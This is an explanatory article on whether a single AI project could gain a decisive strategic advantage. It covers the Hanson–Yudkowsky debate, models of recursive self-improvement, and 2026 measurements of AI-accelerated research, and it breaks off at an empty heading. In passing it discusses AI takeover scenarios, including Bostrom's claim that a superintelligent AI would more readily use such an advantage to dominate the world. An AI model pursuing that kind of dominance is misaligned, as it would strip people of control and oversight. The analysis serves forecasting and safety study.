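# Decisive Strategic Advantage versus Diffusion: Could One AI Project Outpace Everyone Else?

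## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what the dispute is about

Several companies, some with government backing, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2008 a small group of economists, philosophers and AI researchers has argued about how such a competition could end. Some of them expect that AI will at some point do the research that produces better AI, that the first project where this happens will pull far ahead of its rivals, and that nobody will then be able to stop it. Others expect rivals to copy, buy, steal or reinvent the advance, as has happened with most technologies, so that several developers remain close to one another in capability. If the first group is right, the leading project would have what is called a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

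### The terms

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, a project has a DSA when its technology and other advantages are enough for complete world domination. How large those advantages must be depends on the capabilities of everyone else. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum discussion site, notes that a technology able to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party might have to be safe from every present and future attack. A state that could destroy its enemies but could also be destroyed by them would not have a DSA.

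One party must also hold the advantage. Copies of an AI might together outproduce humanity without giving anyone a DSA, if many owners each ran them for their own purposes. Grace calls this the usual outcome for new technologies.

A project could have a DSA and not use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least the means to get one. It could have threatened to bomb any rival nuclear program. Instead, in 1946, it proposed handing nuclear technology to an international agency, but the Soviet Union refused. People in such a position may hold back because they don't want to gamble everything, because they fear their own allies will turn on them next, or because conquest kills people. Bostrom judged that a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to use the advantage,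 since it might not share those inhibitions.

The holder might then create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that interfered so little that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. Some of the routes he describes have no winner, such as the spread of a moral code whose followers favor one another. The dispute over AI concerns only the route in which one project gets ahead of the others.

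Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A takeoff is local if one project leaves all others far behind, and global if many projects advance together, sharing or copying most improvements.

A takeoff's speed is how long it lasts, and its locality depends on how many projects take part. The two are different but connected, because if the leader's whole takeoff takes less time than its lead over the next project, it will finish before the rival begins. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an example of change that was slow and local. Over millions of years, the ancestors of humans drew further and further ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements reached the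 chimpanzee gene pool. As an example of change that would be fast and global, the paper cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the work and the entire world economy doubles within months.

Improvements do spread between countries, and Yudkowsky uses this to explain why the economy with the most knowledge does not keep pulling further ahead of the rest. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at 3, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether AI projects will resemble countries or species in this respect.

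### Who has argued what

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began the debate in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, along with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

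In Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

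The dispute over numbers reflected a disagreement about evidence. Hanson relied on concepts that economists had already tried out on past growth, and he treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the relevant precedents. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain, which did the inventing, had stayed the same throughout that history. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own inventing machinery would break the pattern, and he considered only the origin of life comparable in size. Hanson objected that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's concepts, while Yudkowsky argued that more than one set of concepts fits the historical data, so a good fit with the past settles little about a new kind of machine.

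The two debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to the chronology on LessWrong, a discussion site. Yudkowsky's report followed in 2013, and Hanson wrote another post in 2014. Bostrom's book, also published in 2014, shifted attention to the gap between the leader and the nearest follower. He asked how that gap would be affected by the speed of takeoff and by diffusion, meaning the spread of advances to other projects by any route, whether voluntary or not.

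Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Bostrom in a guest passage published with Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a better technology will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group will usually sell or lease its technology, because a technology becomes more valuable the more widely it is used. Anyone who predicts a DSA therefore has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. Christiano accepted that an abrupt jump in productivity could produce a DSA, but he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a jump of something like 10,000-fold, which he thought unlikely.

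Christiano's reply leaves open whether a lead could build up without a jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, took up that possibility in August 2019 in a post whose title states its thesis, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". The EA Forum (2020) lists the post among its readings on the subject. In 2025 and 2026 the debate shifted increasingly to people who write dated scenarios of an AI race, including Kokotajlo, and to modelers who turn the same mechanisms into equations. The dispute matters partly for practical reasons, because much thinking about AI policy takes for granted that a large enough lead in AI would let its owner disempower every opponent, as the blogger pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*.

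### The two poles

In section 3.9 of his report, Yudkowsky described two extreme cases. *New report*, the post that announced the report, calls them a one-project "foom" and a whole-economy "foom". "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an explosive rise in AI ability.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | A small number lead | Very many |
| Exchange between AIs | Designs differ so much that AIs trade almost nothing they have learned | Designs are alike, and AIs trade knowledge and code freely |
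| New discoveries | Leading projects keep most of their research to themselves | Selling pays far better than private use, so few secrets last |
| Source of improvement | The AI's work on itself, after a basic advance that no other project has | The world economy of AIs, and published research |
| A large AI | Stays one agent with coherent goals | Splits into parts with goals of their own |
| Followers | A seven-day lag grows into a technological gulf | Laggards catch up on cheap knowledge, and leaders do not eliminate them |
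| Outcome | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

The rows need not go together. For example, a few leading projects might publish everything, or one project among thousands might find a basic advance and keep it secret. Yudkowsky argues that the return on reinvested intelligence, meaning how much further an AI can improve itself by using its improved abilities, can outweigh all the other factors. In his example, which he considers too extreme to believe, a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence and molecular manufacturing within five seconds. The runner-up would almost certainly not find the same trick in that time, and the finder would have no reason to sell it, because no buyer could offer as much as the trick itself would bring. With lower returns, there is time for trade and copying, and the other rows begin to matter.

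Yudkowsky leaned toward the local view, mostly because he expected the returns to be large and, to a lesser degree, because the AI designs of the time were so different and incompatible. He partly conceded the second point. Hanson had argued that successful techniques would reduce the variety, and open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. Yudkowsky concluded that the global picture was "not completely unthinkable". He also allowed that the two outcomes might be balanced closely enough for policy to decide between them, for instance by giving a well-intentioned project enough money, computers and researchers to stay ahead.

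A global takeoff might not include people. Nobody can install a new algorithm in a biological brain, so Yudkowsky compares humans to a country whose laws keep out foreign capital. Such a country can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbors grow rich.

### What makes the winner's margin large or small

Hanson had approached the same problem through ordinary business competition. In "Friendliness Factors", a November 2008 post, he imagined several firms developing the next lawn mower or cell phone and asked what determines how much better the best product will be than the second best, the average and the worst.

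Resource variance widens the margin because firms with more unequal resources get more unequal results. Cumulative advantage, where past wins help a firm win again, makes resources more unequal over time. Lumpy design means quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, so a firm that gets those right can end up far ahead.

Interdependence narrows the winner's margin, because a winner that needs inputs from other firms passes part of its gain on to them. Information leaks let competitors copy the best design. Shared standards make leaks more useful, because a firm can more easily understand and apply what it learns about a product built like its own. As the number of competitors grows, the best one's lead over the second best shrinks, while its lead over the average grows.

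Hanson saw these factors producing less lopsided results over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the results of farming and industry were much less extreme. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, partly through shared standards, and saw it as a good sign for the future.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added more. One was structure variance. The more competitors' designs differ, the more their results vary and the fewer standards they are likely to share. Another was recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its own structure. An AI that writes good software might help write its successor, whereas a better lawn mower doesn't help design the next one. He focused mostly on these two factors and cumulative advantage. He thought they explained why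 human brains had taken over the planet but Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had not, even though Engelbart's team had also built tools for building better tools.

Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity. He saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools. So Hanson and Yudkowsky recognized the same causes but disagreed about how much each one mattered. Their main disagreement was about whether an AI could widen its lead by improving itself faster than leaks and standards would narrow it.

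### What a developer has that others could take

How strongly leaks and standards affect today's developers depends on what an AI model consists of. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. Developers start with nearly random weights, run the network over vast amounts of text, images, computer code and other data, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Later they have it practice tasks and reinforce what scores well. All this takes compute, the work of many thousands of specialized chips over weeks or months, and the developer needs more compute afterward to test research ideas and run the model for customers. The developer's methods, called algorithms, include the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting the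 weights, and the choice and order of the training material.

These ingredients differ greatly in how easily they spread. The finished weights are a file, and a thief with suitable chips can run the model without training it, though the file alone is not enough to work out how to make a better one. Researchers who change employers can carry algorithmic ideas in their heads. Competitors can buy or collect similar data, and they can produce some of it by querying the leader's model. Chips, data centers and electricity supplies cannot be copied. A lead based on ideas is therefore much more exposed than a lead based on compute to leakage, which is diffusion that the originating project does not choose.

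AI systems have also become more compatible since 2008, when Yudkowsky observed that AI programs did not exchange what they had learned and that just giving them a common language would take an immense amount of work. The leading developers now train large neural networks in broadly similar ways, so a method that works for one developer will often work for another. This moves one row of the table only part of the way toward the global pole, because a developer still cannot extract a skill from one network's weights and insert it into a network of a different design.

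## How one project could accelerate itself

To leave all the others behind, one project would have to improve faster than they could copy it. The usual explanation for how this could happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research better. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work would also design better machines than any person could. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky's 2013 report focuses on the weak point in this argument. A better AI may well find further improvements, but the process can still slow to a stop if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

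### The loop and its strength

At an AI company, the loop consists of fairly ordinary work. Researchers decide which idea to try, write the code for it, run an experiment on the company's chips and analyze the result. They build the ideas that work into the next large training run, which produces a somewhat better model. That model can do some of the coding, monitoring and analysis for its successor. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop, according to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own use of AI in research.

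Yudkowsky describes the strength of such a loop with a number from nuclear physics, k. A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. For AI, k is the number of further improvements that one improvement triggers. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, which leads to a quarter, and the chain adds up to two improvements. If k is 0.9, it adds up to ten. In both cases the chain dies out, and people have to start a new one for progress to continue. Once k passes 1, each round of improvements is larger than the last and the growth sustains itself.

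The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In the first human-made chain reaction, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, an improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory is like a late neutron. An AI can rewrite its software or rent more servers much sooner, and Yudkowsky's explosion requires a k well above 1 from these quick improvements alone.

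He sketched three cases. In the "fizzle", k is below 1 because each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician get only slightly more done than one. In the "combustion", k is just above 1 and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the "explosion", k is far above 1 and the first AI to reach that point vastly improves itself before anyone else can respond.

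Yudkowsky favored the last case, partly because of evidence from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so further gains in intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder to find. He admitted that this version of the argument is badly oversimplified. It also concerns how hard it is for natural selection to improve brains, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers to improve software.

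### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson found the same loop in the history of tools. Some tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, Hanson noted that such bursts usually run out soon. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

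In November 2008, Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a promising set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it wants to spend millions on improving them quickly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

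Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of brains or industry. He thought farming set too low a standard. But if an innovation did look much larger than farming, he saw no reason why its effects should be smaller.

Hanson then gave a real example. Douglas Engelbart argued in a 1962 paper that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that worked for years with that explicit aim. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. It had a long head start with some of the most important tools of the century, but they did not seem to make its members radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

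Hanson did not think a few missing insights explained this, and he doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should be able to do what UberTool could not.

Yudkowsky replied in a post titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". A mouse and a good text editor speed up part of a toolmaker's work, but the ideas still come from a brain that the tools leave unchanged. For example, if new tools make half of a 100-day project ten times faster, the project takes 55 days. Even if the tools did that half instantly, the project would take 50 days, so better tools could at most double the team's speed. An AI that did all the work, including the thinking, would not have this limit.

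Engelbart's experience is therefore good evidence about loops that depend on human thought, but much weaker evidence about loops without people, and in 2008 there were none of those to examine. His experience does show that a head start and a correct vision aren't enough when the slowest part of the work stays the same.

### Is recursion anything new?

Hanson objected more broadly that economies have always fed their gains back into further growth. People use new inventions to make more inventions and invest the proceeds in research, but world output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, without exploding. Growth depends on many inputs that have to improve together, and people tend to make the easy discoveries first. A formula that reduces all this to a single number that drives its own growth can easily predict an explosion that would not happen in the real economy.

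In his report, Yudkowsky attributes a version of this position to Hanson but cautions that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, a single AI is tiny compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. For some time it would contribute only a small fraction of all progress in computer science and gain more from everyone else's work than from its own.

Yudkowsky gave the same answer he had given to Hanson's historical precedents, that past growth came from brains that people could not improve, whereas an AI could improve itself. His argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years rather than days, provided the leader kept its advances from its rivals throughout.

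By this stage the disagreement was now about how quickly research gets harder and how quickly the researchers get better, and neither man had a measurement of either rate.

### The returns parameter r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, turns that disagreement into something researchers can try to measure. Eth and Davidson assume that AI can do all the work of AI research and that the amount of compute stays fixed from then on, so only software can improve. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including network design, training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools.

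In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling takes less or more than twice as much work as the one before.

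The general version uses a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The level of software, S, is proportional to E^r, where E is cumulative research effort. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The AI workforce has also doubled by then, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2. When r is 1, the time per doubling stays constant and software grows exponentially. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

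Eth and Davidson assume that the first doubling takes a month and work through two values of r. When r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, and when r = 3, each takes 63 percent as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |
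| All five (a 32-fold gain) | 300 | 73 |

If the pattern in the right-hand column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total. Physical limits would eventually stop it, but nobody knows how far those limits are beyond the abilities of the first automated researchers.

In the middle column, where r = 0.7, software never stops improving, and it improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems in 2025 from software, better chips and higher spending combined. A project could therefore gain a lot in that year even though its feedback loop was weakening. Eth and Davidson call any r below 1 a fizzle, but this is a much milder failure than Yudkowsky's fizzle, in which the gains add up to very little.

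The initial speed and the distance to the limits matter as well as r. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models both in more detail. The initial speed could be high because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips that trained a frontier model in 2025 could afterward run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They roughly guess that full automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. But they add that the first AI able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case even ten million copies would amount to only a few thousand experts.

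The best evidence on r comes from the research group Epoch AI, which compared the growth in efficiency of image-recognition programs with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Similar estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AIs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Most of these are above 1, but counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort, and a field's average researcher may have become better or worse over the period. Epoch also measured the compute needed to train an image-recognition program, whereas the toy model is about the compute needed to run an AI.

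### Experiments need compute

The most serious objection to a software-only loop is that AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting. The historical estimates of r may also be too high for a software-only loop, because compute was growing over the period they cover. Each increase in scale let people try methods that had not worked before, which led to new easy discoveries. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would run out of these.

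Eth and Davidson have several answers. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can often stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run begins, stop unpromising runs early and choose better experiments. Some improvements, such as better prompts and better tools around a model, need little compute. After weighing these points, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2. Because that range includes values well below and well above 1, the model doesn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

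Training time is a related obstacle, since the largest training runs take months. Eth and Davidson expect this to slow the project's acceleration but not prevent it. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has used a formula that shows how much the shortage of compute could matter. As Tadepalli (2026) describes it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. Ten times the labor with the same compute then gives about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. If a project's labor grows with its software but its chips can run no more experiments than before,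 r has to exceed about 1.8, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. Epoch's median for image recognition would be too low. But if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the software improves, the same chips can run proportionally more experiments and the threshold returns to 1. The dispute over compute is therefore largely about whether the important experiments can be run with less compute.

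In August 2026, OpenAI put its Astra model under tighter security, and the number of chips assigned to research on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. This is some evidence of strong demand for compute, since researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks.

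### How far the loop had closed by late 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the work in the loop, though people still chose the direction. In September, OpenAI reported how much its researchers were using coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices.

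These figures measure how much work agents attempted, whether or not it succeeded. OpenAI also had an AI classifier estimate how often the agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

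A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November and estimated how often agents finished a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, unaided success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. As in the 100-day project, the jobs that AI does badly will increasingly limit how fast the work goes. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

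*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on the automation of its own research. If the trend continues, one of Anthropic's Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year, though the trend could change well before then.

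METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the models improve, which the share of work done by AI does not settle. Anthropic gave METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, unusually deep access. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

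The public part of the evidence is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarizes the assessment, reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with only the released models, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

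METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli objects that the relevant input is the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and part of the resulting progress comes from those chips. Under his assumptions, AI's own share falls below half. One could also credit AI with the extra chips, since it gave the company the reason to buy them. But a loop that works only when the company keeps adding chips is weaker than the software-only loop that Eth and Davidson describe, and METR's result does not show that a software-only loop exists.

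Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But some evidence suggests that METR did not exaggerate the figure of two. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

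Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

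A doubled pace doesn't settle whether the speed-up compounds, which is the old question about k and r. A company that doubles its speed once and stays there has a better tool, like one of Engelbart's. An explosion requires earlier improvements to keep raising the speed. The hypothetical project with r = 0.7 would also have a large initial speed-up before slowing down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

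Mowshowitz says the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He puts the measured pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that gives dates for the events of an AI race. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The revised forecasts are extrapolated from the measurements, so they add little independent support for a strong loop.

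### When rivals accelerate too

All these measurements compare a company with its own past, but a DSA depends on how that company compares with everyone else. If every leading developer doubles its speed in the same year, AI advances faster but no project gains on another. OpenAI's reports and METR's assessment of Anthropic cover much of the same period of 2026, but their measures are too different to show which company was accelerating faster.

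Some of what makes one developer faster may also help others. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". UberTool's plan to take over industry after industry likewise could work only if the company kept its main improvements to itself while the loop ran. A strong loop gives a project a DSA only if its rivals have weaker loops or start theirs too late, and cannot catch up using what they learn from the leader.

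## Whether progress comes in large steps or many small ones

A project could also get far ahead of its rivals without any feedback loop, by finding one innovation worth more than everything the others have. This is more likely if progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large innovations instead of many small ones.

Suppose AI has to become 1,000 times better to reach some decisive ability, and the gain will come from 1,000 innovations of about 0.7 percent each. A secretive project with a tenth of the world's researchers finds about 100 of these, and its AI becomes twice as good. If the other developers share their work, they find the remaining 900, and their AI becomes about 500 times as good. But if the same gain comes from two innovations of about 32-fold each, the AI of a project that finds either one immediately becomes 32 times better, and the project stays ahead until others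 find or copy the same innovation.

Lumpiness in progress also affects how much warning rivals get. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson describes the extreme case in which all the progress arrives in one step. If the average wait for that step is two centuries, the chance that it arrives is about half a percent in every year, including the next one. If progress consists of many small steps, the wait varies much less, and rivals can guess how many steps remain from those already taken.

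### Architecture and content

Toward the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson decided that his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about locality, and that locality depended on how powerful architecture is. He defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as the small, modular features that developers can add one at a time. In a program that diagnoses diseases, for example, the method of reasoning from symptoms to causes would be architecture, and each fact about a disease would be content.

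If most developers use similar architectures and AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly, but Hanson found it hard to see how one project could race far ahead of the rest. To do that, a project would need a rapid series of architectural insights. He imagined twenty of them, each doubling the system's effectiveness, which is just enough for the project to find the next one. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective. Hanson thought that was still nowhere near enough, so the project would need many more insights, or much more powerful ones.

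Hanson did not work out how large a gain would be enough. A million-fold gain is a hundred times the gain that Christiano later thought a billion-dollar team would need. But Hanson had in mind a much smaller project, which starts with an AI too weak for anyone to notice.

His doubts came partly from experience. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He thought researchers mostly rearranged a few old concepts and neglected content, work on which brought academics little credit. He asked what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful insights, and whether natural selection had ever come across one.

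### What brains show

Yudkowsky replied the next day that he expected large insights to matter more in AI than unavoidable detail, because the human brain is so badly designed. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He saw no reason to think the brain's software was any closer to its limits. Evolution had added it in small steps to an ape's brain that had never been adapted for general intelligence, and people make systematic mistakes even on very simple problems.

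Yudkowsky also noted that a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA but understand very little of what we do. He concluded that a better or larger mind can do things that no number of lesser minds can, and he thought Hanson's models left this out by treating AIs as cheaper, more numerous people.

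In another post, Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorized what various acids do and found their work extremely difficult. The work became much easier once scientists understood chemistry. Hanson replied that some systems really are a mass of details, and people can master them only by learning those details. Anyone who relies on future insights has to ask how often they occur and how many the task needs, and he did not find AI's record encouraging. The brain's visible flaws show that better designs are possible, but they are poor evidence that anyone will find those designs quickly. Yudkowsky agreed that whether compact insights exist and how long they take to find are separate questions.

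In the 2019 interview, Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his view if researchers found important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. He read the research as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements. That doesn't clearly favor his side, because if modest changes to an ape's brain led to farming, science and spaceflight, then small steps in design can have enormous effects. Hanson thinks the changes had these effects because they let people pass innovations on to one another, so knowledge accumulated across a whole population. On that account, a single isolated AI would lack the main thing that made humans powerful, unless it could absorb what people had already learned.

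### The record of innovation

Hanson thought the best guide was how much past innovation had come in large steps. Economists and historians who study innovation generally find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, with an occasional large one. Hanson's example is a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Speed and energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. One reason is that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well. Hanson saw the same pattern in software, where large teams build broadly capable products such as operating systems and no single innovation makes much difference.

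Hanson also used citation counts. A few papers get far more citations than the rest, but they account for a fairly small share of the total. If you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year, most fields have nearly the same distribution. Hanson took this as a sign that AI research is no lumpier than other research.

Citations may be a poor test of how much advances differ in size, because they might reflect only a paper's rank. If researchers in every field cited the biggest advance most, the second biggest somewhat less, and so on, every field would produce the same curve, even if the biggest advance in one field was worth a thousand times as much as the biggest in another. Hanson acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely.

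AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines whether progress is likely to jump suddenly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human mental abilities. AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of progress at the earlier pace that would have produced the same gain, so an advance that achieves 50 years of progress at once is a 50-year discontinuity. Large discontinuities are extremely rare among technologies in general, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more prone to them, although it considers the question open.

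Hanson himself names nuclear weapons as an exception. The physicists and engineers who built the first bomb made many small advances, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. Then the first test, in July 1945, released energy equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Much of the argument between the two camps is about whether to measure progress by the research, which was gradual in this case, or by the resulting capability, which jumped.

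### AlphaGo Zero

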